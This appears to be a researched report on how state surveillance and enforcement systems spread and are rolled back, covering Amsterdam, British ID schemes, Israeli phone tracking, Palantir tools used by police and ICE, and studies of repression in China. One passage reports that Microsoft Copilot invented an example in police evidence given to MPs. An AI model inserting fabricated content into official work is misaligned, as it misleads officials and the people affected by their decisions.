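In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the adjusted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners. Some of the excess flags were due to the training data, in which more than half of the past cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this problem by raising the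 threshold, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the trial, although some of the team wanted another 12 months to improve the model. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had demanded in March 2022 that the city stop the project, but the city had continued. The test results persuaded officials after these objections had failed to, though the child-benefit scandal had also given them good reason to fear defending a biased system. Stopping was probably easier because the project was small, at roughly €535,000, and the city had built it in house. Sania and colleagues suggest that setting clear criteria for success before a trial makes it easier for officials to end it without embarrassment.

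After the software was withdrawn, everyone it had covered was still monitored. Caseworkers went back to screening every application themselves, for the same purpose and on the same grounds. The city's own analysis had found that the caseworkers, too, were biased against women and Dutch nationals.

### The British identity card

The British identity card was meant to spread from foreigners to citizens. Tony Blair's government proposed it to combat identity theft, benefit fraud, crime and terrorism, according to Out-Law News' *Government to scrap ID card scheme within 100 days*, and Parliament passed the Identity Cards Act in 2006. In November 2008, the Home Office began giving cards to foreigners with visas to study, work or marry in Britain. ITPro's *First ID cards go to foreign nationals* reports that citizens were due to get them from the next year, beginning with workers at two airports.

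By July 2009, the estimated cost of Britain's national identity card scheme had reached £4.9 billion, and ministers said the card would not be compulsory for British citizens. Only about 12,000 people ever signed up, according to Dark Reading's *Britain scraps biometric national ID cards*. A coalition of two parties that had both opposed the scheme took office in May 2010 and abolished it that year. The government destroyed the register behind the cards, including the fingerprints and photographs, according to *Identity cards and new identity and passport service suppliers*. The election stopped the spread while very few citizens had a card and hardly any service depended on one, and abolition might have been much harder ten years later.

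In Britain, foreigners from outside Europe had to keep their cards. That fits the idea that governments retreat first where voters are affected, but European law also required Britain to issue them biometric residence permits. Britain has since replaced most of the permits with eVisas, online records that migrants use to prove their status.

In September 2025, Keir Starmer's government revived the idea of an identity scheme for everyone by announcing a digital ID. The stated aim was again to deal with foreigners, this time by curbing illegal migration, but anyone starting a job would have needed the ID to prove their right to work. The government made the ID optional in January 2026. Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) explains that ministers still intended to make digital right-to-work checks mandatory.

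Andy Burnham dropped the UK's digital ID scheme in July 2026, as he was about to replace Starmer as prime minister. His spokesperson said the money should go to things like the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026), which gives an estimated cost of £1.8 billion over three years. The plan had met strong public opposition. The Institute for Government, a think tank, blames a secretive and rushed process with no budget, in which ministers consulted the public only at the end.

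Some of the scheme's intended functions continue without it. Employers must still check every new worker's right to work. The government is still building a phone wallet for official documents, though a lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *The UK national digital ID is dead* says this was always a separate project. Liberty's *Digital ID* (2026) argues that many of the scheme's aims survive in eVisas and other digital identity programmes. Neither the 2010 abolition nor the 2026 decision removed migrants' duty to prove who they are through a government system.

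### Israel's phone tracking

Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, had a phone-tracking system for counter-terrorism. According to WUNC (2021), the agency usually monitors Palestinian and Israeli extremists. In March 2020, the government told it to track the whole public's exposure to Covid. The system compared the past locations of infected people's phones with those of other phones, and people who had apparently been close to a carrier received a text message ordering them to isolate. Within weeks, the monitoring had a new purpose and covered millions more people, whether or not they were suspected of anything.

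The Supreme Court soon ruled that the government needed a law for the Shin Bet's tracking, and the tracking stopped in June. When infections rose again in July, parliament passed a law that let the government authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time if there was no suitable alternative. In Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), the legal scholar Tamar Hostovsky Brandes writes that the government in practice renewed the authorisation automatically. She also argues that having the Shin Bet's system available made ministers less keen to develop a civilian one.

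On March 1, 2021, Israel's Supreme Court ruled six to one that the government could no longer use phone tracking of Covid-19 carriers so broadly. The government had to set clear criteria and could have the Shin Bet trace only carriers who refused to cooperate with ordinary contact tracing, according to the Israeli government's *The legality of using surveillance technology*. CTech's *Israel's Supreme Court curbs use of phone tracking for Covid-19 carriers* (2021) reports that the judges feared an emergency measure was becoming permanent. They also noted that Israel now had more human contact tracers and a vaccination campaign. Accuracy was another concern, since about 40% of the isolation messages turned out to be unjustified, for instance because the system treated people on different floors of a building as close contacts.

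The court left the law in place, and the Shin Bet kept its technology. In late November 2021, the government brought back tracking for people with the Omicron variant and dropped it within days. Israel therefore reversed most of the spread to the general public, but the agency continued to monitor its usual targets, whom the ruling did not affect.

### City bans on predictive policing

In June 2020, Santa Cruz in California became the first American city to ban predictive policing. Its police had started using PredPol in 2011, but a new chief had already suspended it in 2017. New Orleans passed a ban in December 2020 and Oakland in January 2021. All three bans came after the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020 set off nationwide protests. Supporters argued that forecasts based on police records would send officers back to the same Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

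New Orleans ended a six-year relationship with Palantir in 2018 after journalists revealed a secret programme that they described as predictive policing, according to Wilding and Milmo in *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*. Palantir disputes that description.

Many police forces stopped using prediction tools without a ban. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, citing the cost during the pandemic, after years of campaigning against it. The German state of Baden-Württemberg gave up its burglary-forecasting software in 2019, and police in Durham, England, stopped using a tool that predicted whether people they arrested would reoffend. Chicago closed its risk-score programme after the grants ran out. Redden and colleagues collected 61 cases of cancelled systems, and the most common reason was official doubt about whether the system worked.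 This was a factor in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, and legal action in 19. Most cases had more than one cause, so these counts can't show which was decisive.

A city ban binds the city's own police, but not the county sheriff or federal agents working on the same streets. A council can also loosen a ban later. The New Orleans ordinance of 2020 had banned face recognition as well, but in July 2022, with violent crime rising, the council let police use it again to investigate violent offences. Santa Cruz's ban lets the council approve predictive software if it finds that the technology is supported by peer-reviewed research and will not perpetuate bias.

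### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act reaches further than a city ban because it binds police in most member states. Denmark is exempt from the two prohibitions on police described here, and Ireland is partly exempt. Since February 2, 2025, the Act has prohibited AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely" on profiling or on their personality traits. The Act's preamble lists nationality, number of children, debts and type of car among the details that should not be enough for such a prediction.

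Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places, because they don't rate a person. The word "solely" leaves the largest gap, since a police force might argue that its scores also rely on arrests, or that an officer reviews each one. Chicago's scores would be a hard case because they used arrest records but were not about any particular crime. The scope of the ban will remain unclear until courts decide such cases.

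The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

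Even then, a country must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start at once and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. London police's current use of cameras would not meet these rules. A watchlist of 15,000 people that includes anyone wanted by the courts is much broader than the exceptions allow, and so are checks on sex offenders whom nobody suspects of a new crime. Using cameras to find someone like Glukhin, who had failed to give notice of a one-man protest, would also be illegal.

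The Act does not, however, ban searches of recorded footage, so police can film a crowd and look for faces later. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security or military purposes. Governments often describe political opponents they want to watch as a security threat, so this exemption could apply where surveillance is most dangerous.

### The German ruling on police data

On February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their combined databases automatically. Hesse's police were already doing so with Palantir software. Such a program can link a suspect to an address, a car and everyone who appears in the same files, including witnesses and victims. The court reasoned that although the police already hold these records, combining them produces new knowledge about people and so intrudes separately on their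 right to control their own data.

Both laws allowed such analysis to help prevent certain serious crimes, without requiring a sufficiently specific danger. The court found this unconstitutional and held that police need stronger grounds for more intrusive analysis. If police use large amounts of data and powerful methods, there must be at least an identifiable danger to something especially important, such as a person's life or liberty. Legislators can accept weaker grounds if they restrict the data and the methods.

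The court struck down Hamburg's law but let Hesse keep using its software under restrictions until the end of September 2023. Hesse passed a new law in time and kept the software. The ruling made police justify their searches better, but they did not have to give up the technology.

Britain has no comparable ruling. Wilding and Milmo describe a trial in which Bedfordshire Police use Palantir software to combine data from nine forces, including records on victims, witnesses and children. The police documents mention profiles of people "about to commit a criminal offence", though Palantir denies that its software is used for predictive policing. Palantir says that in its first eight days of use, the software helped the force find over 120 young people who might be abused or exploited. The force hoped to extend the system nationally.

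### The main cases compared

The table covers the main cases described so far. These cases were also chosen selectively, so the share in which monitoring was stopped or reversed is not an estimate of how often that happens.

| Case | People | Purposes | Grounds | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE monitoring | From about 1,300 migrants in 2005 to about 184,000 in 2026 | Making people attend hearings and check-ins | Weaker since 2025, when ICE ordered ankle tags "whenever possible" | Enrolment about half its peak; ankle tags increasing |
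| Tags in England and Wales | From defendants to offenders, prison leavers and migrants | Curfews; later also location trails, sobriety and solving crimes | A court order, release from prison or immigration bail | Growing |
| South African fingerprints | From prisoners and African workers to nearly everyone | Labour and pass controls; later identity books and welfare | No suspicion needed | Pass laws gone; national register remains |
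| UK DNA database | From people charged to people arrested, then mostly those convicted | Solving crimes; later also finding suspects through relatives | An arrest to take a sample; usually a conviction to keep the profile | Cut back in 2013 |
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers and irregular migrants, now from age six | Asylum claims; later policing and migration control | An asylum claim, or irregular entry or stay | Growing, but excludes EU citizens |
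| Aadhaar | Every resident from the start | Welfare and tax; other services if the customer agrees | No suspicion needed | Limited by a court in 2018, then partly reopened |
| British live face recognition | Everyone who passes a camera | Finding wanted and missing people; checking sex offenders | A place on the watchlist | Growing |
| Flock | Every passing car | Local crime; later also immigration and protests | A place on a hotlist, or a reason typed by an officer | Growing |
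| Moscow metro | Passengers | Security and fares; also detaining protesters | Past protest can be enough | Growing |
| Chicago risk scores | From 426 people to 398,684 | Preventing shootings; also tougher prosecution | An arrest, even without a conviction | Closed in 2019 |
| Xinjiang platform | Everyone in the region, but with consequences mainly for Turkic Muslims | Security and detention; also vetting for jobs and aid | Foreign calls, religious practice or phone habits can be enough | Growing |
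| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Welfare applicants | Finding incorrect applications | An application for welfare | Dropped in 2023; caseworkers still screen everyone |
| British identity card | Foreigners, then about 12,000 volunteers | Proving identity and the right to work | No suspicion needed | Abolished for citizens in 2010; migrants now have eVisas |
| British digital ID | Planned for anyone starting a job, then made optional | Proving the right to work | No suspicion needed | Dropped in 2026 before launch |
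| Israeli phone tracking | From terrorism suspects to the whole public | Counter-terrorism; later also Covid contact tracing | Being near a carrier was enough | Covid use restricted in 2021 and since ended |

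## What AI changes in enforcement

Enforcing a rule takes four steps: detecting a breach, identifying the person responsible, deciding what to do, and acting. In AI-enabled enforcement, AI does some or all of this work.

Speed cameras automated all four steps for one simple offence before the current generation of AI. The camera detects a speeding car, software reads the number plate, and in many countries an agency then posts a standard fine with little or no human involvement, as Custers explains in *The right to break the law?* (2023). In 2020, Dutch authorities recorded 7.8 million traffic offences in a country of about 17 million people.

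Speed limits are easy to enforce automatically because a sensor can measure speed and the penalty can be sent by letter. Evidence of most other offences is in messages, photographs and case files. Until recently a person had to review these, but AI can now do it too.

| Step | Automated before | What AI does in 2026 | Where people are still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Speed cameras, tag alerts, number-plate hotlists | Searches seized phones, translates messages, looks for patterns across databases | Choosing what to look for; checking flags |
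| Identify | Fingerprint, face and plate matching | Combines records into a profile; estimates where someone lives | Confirming matches; finding people in person |
| Decide | Standard fines | Summarises evidence, scores people, suggests targets | Charging, sentencing, ordering most arrests |
| Act | Posting fines, blocking online accounts | Drafts documents, helps with logistics | Arrests, searches, home visits, detention |

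Statewatch reports that researchers found 27 AI tools in use by police, prosecutors, prisons and probation services in England and Wales, and another 27 in trials. Of all the tools they mapped, 40% used generative AI, which produces new text or images, for at least one task. In welfare, Amsterdam's abandoned model would have automated only part of detection, because caseworkers would still have investigated the applications it flagged.

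Detectives could always look through a seized phone, but when it held years of messages they had to choose what to read. Bedfordshire Police's Palantir system can now translate messages on seized phones, recognise pictures of cocaine and cannabis, and map where a phone's owner has been, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*. Five other forces, which police chiefs refuse to name, use a system called Prometheus to compare the contents of phones with police intelligence. They use it mainly to investigate child sexual abuse, but police plan to extend it to a "far wider range" of offences.

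People still make most of the decisions that can take away someone's liberty, but some of them now rely on text written by AI. *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns* (Jaffer, 2026) describes how the chief of West Midlands Police apologised to MPs for giving them false evidence about a decision to ban fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, which invented one of the examples in the evidence. A researcher quoted by Statewatch warns that AI could similarly add something to a witness statement and make a weak case look strong enough to prosecute. The government wants every force to use AI to review and summarise evidence by 2027. An officer would have to read the whole file to notice that a summary includes something the witness never said.

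### How ICE chooses where to go

In April 2025, ICE gave Palantir a contract worth almost $30 million to develop ImmigrationOS, software for "targeting and enforcement prioritization", according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. The software would also help the agency find people and manage logistics.

ICE also uses a Palantir tool called ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes the tool based on internal ICE documents. ELITE maps possible deportation targets, compiles a dossier on each person and scores how likely it is that their address is current. Its data comes from government databases, commercial data brokers and the open internet. Mobile Fortify, by contrast, helps agents identify someone they have already stopped.

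The Department of Homeland Security describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that produces "normalized address data" and should not be the "principal basis" for legally significant decisions. That description keeps ELITE out of the department's "high impact" category of AI, which has stricter rules. But officers have testified that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas. Both descriptions could be accurate, since agents can plan raids by putting a list of addresses on a map. The testimony is better evidence of how agents use the tool.

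*Repression as a service* (Skinner, 2026), a blog post fiercely critical of ICE, quotes an official's testimony in an Oregon case. The official said agents would go to a denser area rather than to a single house where the target had perhaps a 10% chance of living. Address data too weak to justify visiting one house can therefore still guide a raid. On a street with 50 such addresses, targets would live at five on average, and agents would find nobody they were looking for at the other 45.

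Used this way, ELITE resembles place-based predictive policing, and it affects neighbours who aren't in the data. Where agents can stop people partly because of how they look or sound, people who live near suspected immigrants have more reason to expect a stop, so monitoring spreads to them on weaker grounds.

New records indicate that ICE wants to feed data bought from the broker LexisNexis into a Palantir system, according to Cox (2026), in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, found that ICE recruits could use ELITE, a Palantir app, before passing background checks, and that the government never published the privacy assessment the law requires.

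Even with all this software, ICE still pays contractors bonuses to find people, according to YAC News' *ICE pays bounties to find immigrants as AI tools misidentify people* (2026). A confidence score can suggest which address to visit, but someone still has to find out who lives there.

### The cost of attention

The history of monitoring suggests an argument about what AI will do to its limits:

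1. The cost of human attention used to limit monitoring.
2. AI greatly reduces that cost.
3. Many legal limits on monitoring assumed that it would stay expensive.
4. Therefore those limits will fail unless governments or courts replace them.

The US Supreme Court came close to this reasoning in *United States v. Jones* (2012), after police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks took a large team, so police did it only in unusually important cases.

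Alito gave no figures, so Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated the costs in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. Following someone covertly by car takes five officers at $50 an hour each and five cars at $5 an hour each, which comes to $275 an hour, or $184,800 for 28 days. Two officers need an hour to install a GPS device and another hour to remove it, which costs $200. With a $40 monthly fee, the total is $240, or 36 cents an hour. The cheapest phone company charged police $30 a month to track a customer, or about 4 cents an hour.

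These estimates cover only collecting the locations. AI makes a difference in interpreting them. Suppose the device records a position every minute, which gives 40,320 positions in 28 days. At about 25 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that language models read), the log comes to roughly a million tokens. If a capable model costs $5 per million tokens, and a human analyst would need eight hours at $50 an hour, reading and summarising the log would cost about $5 with AI and $400 with the analyst.

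| Method, for 28 days | Collection only | With a human analyst | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $184,800 | Officers see where the suspect goes | Not needed |
| GPS device | $240 | $640 | $245 |
| Phone company, cheapest | $30 | $430 | $35 |

Phone tracking with AI costs less than a five-thousandth as much as the five cars. Most of that saving came from GPS and mobile phones, well before AI could read the results. AI removes most of the remaining cost, cutting phone tracking from $430 to $35. If the model cost ten times as much, the total would be $80. With the most expensive phone company, which charged $2,800, AI would hardly change the total. If ordinary software first reduced the log to a few hundred stops, AI could read them for about ten cents.

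Bankston and Soltani propose that courts apply constitutional limits to any new technique that makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper, because it violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions. The court allowed police to follow cars with radio beepers, which cost less than half as much as covert pursuit without one, but objected to GPS, which was nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper over 28 days. If judges also counted the cost of reading the data, AI could make the cheapest phone tracking ten times cheaper and so trigger the limits, but it could not do the same for GPS.

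One objection is that the rule punishes the police for being efficient. Bankston and Soltani reply that efficiency is welcome, but a sudden, radical increase in police power needs new legal constraints to prevent abuse. They admit the figure of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

### What else limits enforcement

The first premise is only partly right. In South Africa, a shortage of clerks left hundreds of thousands of fingerprints unsearchable. Custers cites research showing that police often switch off number-plate readers because they produce more hits than officers can follow up. But England has kept expanding electronic tagging even though officials record an outcome for only about a quarter of potential breaches. Scarce attention seems to have limited what officials did with monitoring more than how many people they monitored, so cheap AI could make existing systems more intrusive without adding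 anyone to them.

The third premise fits American law on searches in public better than it fits some newer European rules. The European Court of Human Rights objected to keeping innocent people's DNA, regardless of the cost. Germany's constitutional court and the EU's AI Act addressed automated analysis directly. These limits could fail for other reasons, such as loopholes or weak regulators, but falling costs alone would not undermine them. American courts have also replaced a lost practical limit with a legal one, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled in 2018 on phone companies' location records. Soltani (2014) had warned in *The Cost of Surveillance* that once surveillance costs almost nothing, only outdated laws will limit it. The Supreme Court's ruling updated the law for phone companies, but the government's view is that it did not do so for data that brokers sell.

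Reading is also only part of the work. Tracking a million people for 28 days at $35 each would cost $35 million. If the AI flagged 1% of them and each flag took an investigator one working day to check, a police force would need 500 full-time investigators for those four weeks. Prosecutors and courts would then have to handle any remaining cases.

AI could also check many of the flags, and do it more thoroughly than a tired officer. A location log can clear a suspect as easily as it can incriminate one, if somebody asks the system to look for both kinds of evidence. But a second AI that reads the same wrong record may repeat the mistake, and acting on it can cause serious harm. The Washington Examiner's *An AI camera error put a baby at gunpoint* (2026) describes body camera footage from Arkansas, where police held a couple with a baby at gunpoint because a plate reader had wrongly flagged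 their car as stolen. A phone call to the car's registered owner before the stop might have prevented this.

Detention space is harder to expand than software. ICE detains fewer than one person for every 100 outside detention whom it wants to deport or who have open cases. Faster deportations would free beds sooner, but each one still needs staff and transport. Penalties such as fines, benefit cuts and ankle tags don't need detention space, so AI is likely to expand their use first.

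Political resistance can also stop a system that is technically ready. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, blocked a £50 million deal for the Metropolitan Police to use Palantir's AI to automate intelligence analysis in criminal investigations. The stated reason was that the force had not shown the deal was good value for money. A cheaper offer might therefore succeed. Palantir took legal action and later settled, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*. Public opinion depends on how the question is worded. About eight in ten Londoners support the police adopting new technology, but when asked about AI in general, 40% oppose police use of it and 33% support it.

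So the argument's conclusion is too strong. Cheap AI weakens limits on enforcement that depended on nobody having time to look, but it does much less to those that depend on a judge's approval, a vote or space to detain people.

### Using AI on the police

The Metropolitan Police has also used Palantir's software in a pilot to look for misconduct by its own officers. The pilot combines records the force already held, such as those on absence, overtime and misuse of computer systems. The software might flag, for example, an officer who is rarely at work but has declared a second job. The force says the software supports professional judgement and does not replace it.

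In April 2026, the force announced the results of one week's work using the new software and other tools:

| Suspected problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Serious corruption and crime, including sexual abuse of authority | Two officers arrested; two more suspended |
| Abuse of the shift-rostering system | 98 officers assessed for misconduct; about 500 sent prevention notices |
| Breaking the rules on working from home | 42 senior officers assessed for misconduct |
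| Failing to declare membership of the Freemasons | 12 officers investigated; 30 sent prevention notices |

Most of these cases concern rosters and attendance, as one would expect from software that reads personnel records. A cash bribe may leave no trace in those records. The results are still impressive if the suspicions hold up, because nobody has time to check by hand for false overtime claims and missed days. The cases include 42 senior officers, which suggests that the force didn't look only at people with little power.

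Police officers can complain more effectively than most monitored people. A group representing frontline officers accused the Met of "Big Brother" tactics, according to The Justice Gap's *Met using Palantir AI to root out corrupt officers* (2026). Within days, the Met was considering using AI more widely in criminal investigations, Feldman reported in *Met could expand Palantir AI use*. That would have given the technology a new purpose and extended it to many people outside the police. Khan's decision stopped the larger deal, but Palantir's UK chief executive said in December that the misconduct pilot was still running.

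The force's leaders chose what this monitoring of officers looks for and decide what to publish, so it differs from letting the public monitor the police. Anna Cardoso of Liberty told the London Assembly that freedom of information requests produce too little information about how police use AI, and that very few forces follow the transparency standard they all signed up to in 2023. Outsiders could use the same software to look for patterns in complaints or stop-and-search records, but they would need access to the data, or an independent body with the power to demand it.

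### Should every breach have consequences?

If detecting violations became nearly free, a government could try to enforce every rule every time. Custers argues that this would stop law from developing. He compares legal change to evolution, in which a species needs genetic variation to adapt. Many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. Under apartheid in South Africa and segregation in the United States, the procedures for changing unjust laws were unfair, so people often had to disobey before anyone would listen. Perfect enforcement would have suppressed that disobedience.

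Custers wants people to keep enough discretion to notice when a rule has become unfair or doesn't suit a particular case. For example, a court can cancel a speeding fine for a man who was driving his wife to hospital because her waters had broken. Custers does not claim that anyone has a legal right to break the law, or that stronger enforcement is bad in itself. He adds that AI might learn to recognise such exceptions. If so, its ability to examine each case with little human effort could make automated enforcement more humane than a speed camera, which measures only speed.

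Technology can also make it impossible to break a rule, which leaves nothing to detect or punish. *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) gives the example of GPS-controlled golf carts that cannot leave their path. If a car could not exceed the speed limit, a man rushing to hospital could not speed and then contest the fine.

In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Günther (2026) discusses a proposal for personalised laws, which might give one driver a limit of 51.2 miles per hour on a rainy Tuesday afternoon. He worries that citizens with individual rules could not easily compare their treatment or object together, and that people who never had to decide whether to obey might lose the habit of judging whether a law was right. He thinks the danger is a matter of degree, and sees little reason to object to a car that won't start for a drunk driver.

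The opposing view is that tolerating breaches is unjust because officials decide whose breaches to tolerate. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* sets out this case, although its title calls the appeal of perfect enforcement false. In this view, punishing everyone who broke the law would make the saying "show me the man, and I'll show you the crime" obsolete. Bad laws would also anger so many people that politicians would have to change them.

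Selective enforcement is a serious objection to Custers's argument. Blasphemy laws faded because the authorities stopped enforcing them against anybody. In New York, by contrast, most of the people police stopped for years were Black or Latino, so other residents had a better chance of getting away with the same offences. Tolerance improves the law more when it applies to everyone, for instance through a published decision not to prosecute, than when each officer chooses whom to let off.

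The claim that perfect enforcement would fix bad laws holds only if the people hurt by the enforcement have political power. Drivers who receive unfair fines can vote, and in Iowa, supporters of a ban on traffic cameras argued that drivers deserved "a sporting chance" of getting away with a violation. ICE uses ELITE to find migrants, most of whom can't vote, so strict enforcement against them could continue for years without a politician losing an election over it.

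AI is likely to make detection nearly complete long before courts and prisons can deal with everyone it detects. Officials would then have evidence against a large part of the population but could punish only a few, which would make it easier to choose a person first and then find a crime to charge them with. Published priorities or random selection would restrict that choice. A speed camera does this crudely by flagging any driver who passes too fast, whoever they are.

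## Does digital monitoring keep authoritarian governments in power?

Coups used to be the greatest danger to a dictator. Between 1946 and 2000 they ended about a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that fell, while protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017 coups ended only 9% and protests 23%, according to *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020). If monitoring prevents protests, it could therefore help rulers stay in power.

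Digital monitoring helps keep an authoritarian government in power only if it finds or deters opponents, this reduces unrest, and some of the unrest it prevents would have been serious enough to threaten the government. Most studies test only one of these steps. The most detailed data come from China, where the same party has ruled throughout, so researchers can measure protests and arrests but can't compare a government that fell with one that survived.

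### Do the regimes that use it last longer?

Frantz and colleagues compared dictatorships around the world and scored each one for digital repression, using experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and creating state-controlled social media. Only one of the six is a form of monitoring, and none involves cameras or face recognition.

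In the data, 41 regimes collapsed between 2001 and 2017, and the average risk of collapse was 3.7% a year. The annual risk was about 1.3 percentage points lower for a regime that scored one point higher, which is slightly more than a standard deviation. Over ten years, that difference would reduce the chance of collapse from roughly 31% to 22%.

This doesn't prove that digital repression protects a regime, because a government with loyal police and a strong ruling party is likely both to last and to control the internet. Frantz and colleagues therefore also compared each regime with itself over time, and found that its risk of collapse hardly changed when it increased digital repression. The difference between regimes also lost statistical significance under two other common methods. With only 41 collapses, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

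The results on protest are stronger. When a regime's score rose by one point, the chance of at least one anti-government protest the next year fell by four to six percentage points, from an average of 58%. Torture and political killings tended to increase, which suggests that governments use digital tools more to choose targets for violence than to replace violence. In Egypt, the authorities reportedly installed spying software on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. The data end in 2017, so all of this describes an earlier generation of technology.

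### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinese police forces that bought face recognition in the 2010s. It combined nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of news coverage. The episodes include public demands and threats of boycotts as well as demonstrations.

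Police bought more face recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. The purchases therefore seem to have changed how the police worked, and were probably not just for show.

This buying pattern makes it hard to tell whether the technology works. Places with more unrest buy more of it, so a simple comparison between places could make face recognition look like a cause of unrest. Following each place over time could make the technology look effective even if it isn't, because police tend to buy it after an unusually bad quarter, when unrest might have died down anyway.

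The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which can make unrest more or less likely and which police can't control. They used a statistical program to search 18 weather measures, such as rain, thunder and visibility, for combinations that predicted local unrest, especially when there was already unrest elsewhere in the country. They then checked whether the same kind of weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more face recognition. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in each technology.

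| What the area already had more of | Effect of weather that favours unrest |
|---|---|
| Police face recognition | About a quarter smaller |
| Police face recognition together with cameras | About half as large |
| Cameras alone | No clear difference |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear difference |

The last row helps rule out the explanation that face recognition is just a sign of a rich or well-run area. If it were, purchases by hospitals and schools should have shown the same pattern as purchases by police.

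The estimate for police face recognition is imprecise, with plausible values ranging from roughly no effect to a reduction of about half. Purchases, unlike the weather, were not random, so areas that bought more may have differed in unmeasured ways, such as having more informers. Beraja and colleagues checked whether past unrest, police hiring or local leaders' career ambitions could explain the result, and found no sign that they did.

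Police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Firms whose first contract came from the police after local unrest produced about ten more software products within two years than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These firms were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another public body. The researchers see a possible cycle in which repression funds innovation that makes further repression more effective.

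The paper does not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression. Most of the new products were small improvements, and an autocracy can also discourage innovation, for example by seizing successful companies.

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, also finds that cameras do little to prevent protests unless the people they film can be identified. The researchers used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images from across China, and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but there may have been more 200 to 400 metres away. The number of cameras in a city made no reliable difference to its total number of protests. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, particularly if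 they also had many cameras.

The paper's explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, while face recognition lets police find organisers before a protest grows. This is plausible and fits the weather study. But the citywide result is an association, and cities that invest in face recognition may also spend more on ordinary policing, which could explain some of the result.

### Arrests and public services

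A ruler who can't tell committed opponents from mildly unhappy citizens has to keep everyone fairly content, for example by paying for welfare and public services. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, arresting them may be cheaper. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2021) tests this idea using the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached Chinese counties at different times.

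The first phase, which the government completed in 2005, linked population databases to identity scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and railway stations. If someone on a police list booked a ticket to Beijing to submit a petition, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and districts between 2008 and 2012. Xu compared how spending and arrests changed in places with and without a completed system.

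Spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew 4% to 12% more in counties with the first phase. After the cameras arrived, the pilot counties each recorded about 0.1 extra political arrests a year. That is a large increase relative to the average of 0.13, but it adds up to only about 60 extra arrests a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, because the records include only cases that human rights groups learned about.

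Spending on welfare and agriculture and the number of hospital beds grew more slowly in counties with surveillance, though Xu stresses that this was not an absolute cut. Surveillance had no clear effect on school enrolment. Some of the other measures are less convincing. For example, Xu counts grain and cotton harvests as signs of public investment, but harvests could also have fallen because towns were spreading over farmland.

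By 2017, arrests in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. The first explanation would mean that surveillance had worked and the second that it had stopped working, but the data can't show which is right.

### Obedience that wears off

A newer study, *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2026), suggests that the effect on ordinary citizens doesn't last. It estimates how people responded to two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with two national surveys. New surveillance made people significantly more compliant at first, but the effect faded, and even stronger surveillance could not keep compliance at its early level. Chen and Zhan think people get used to being watched and revise their estimate of the risk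 of breaking rules.

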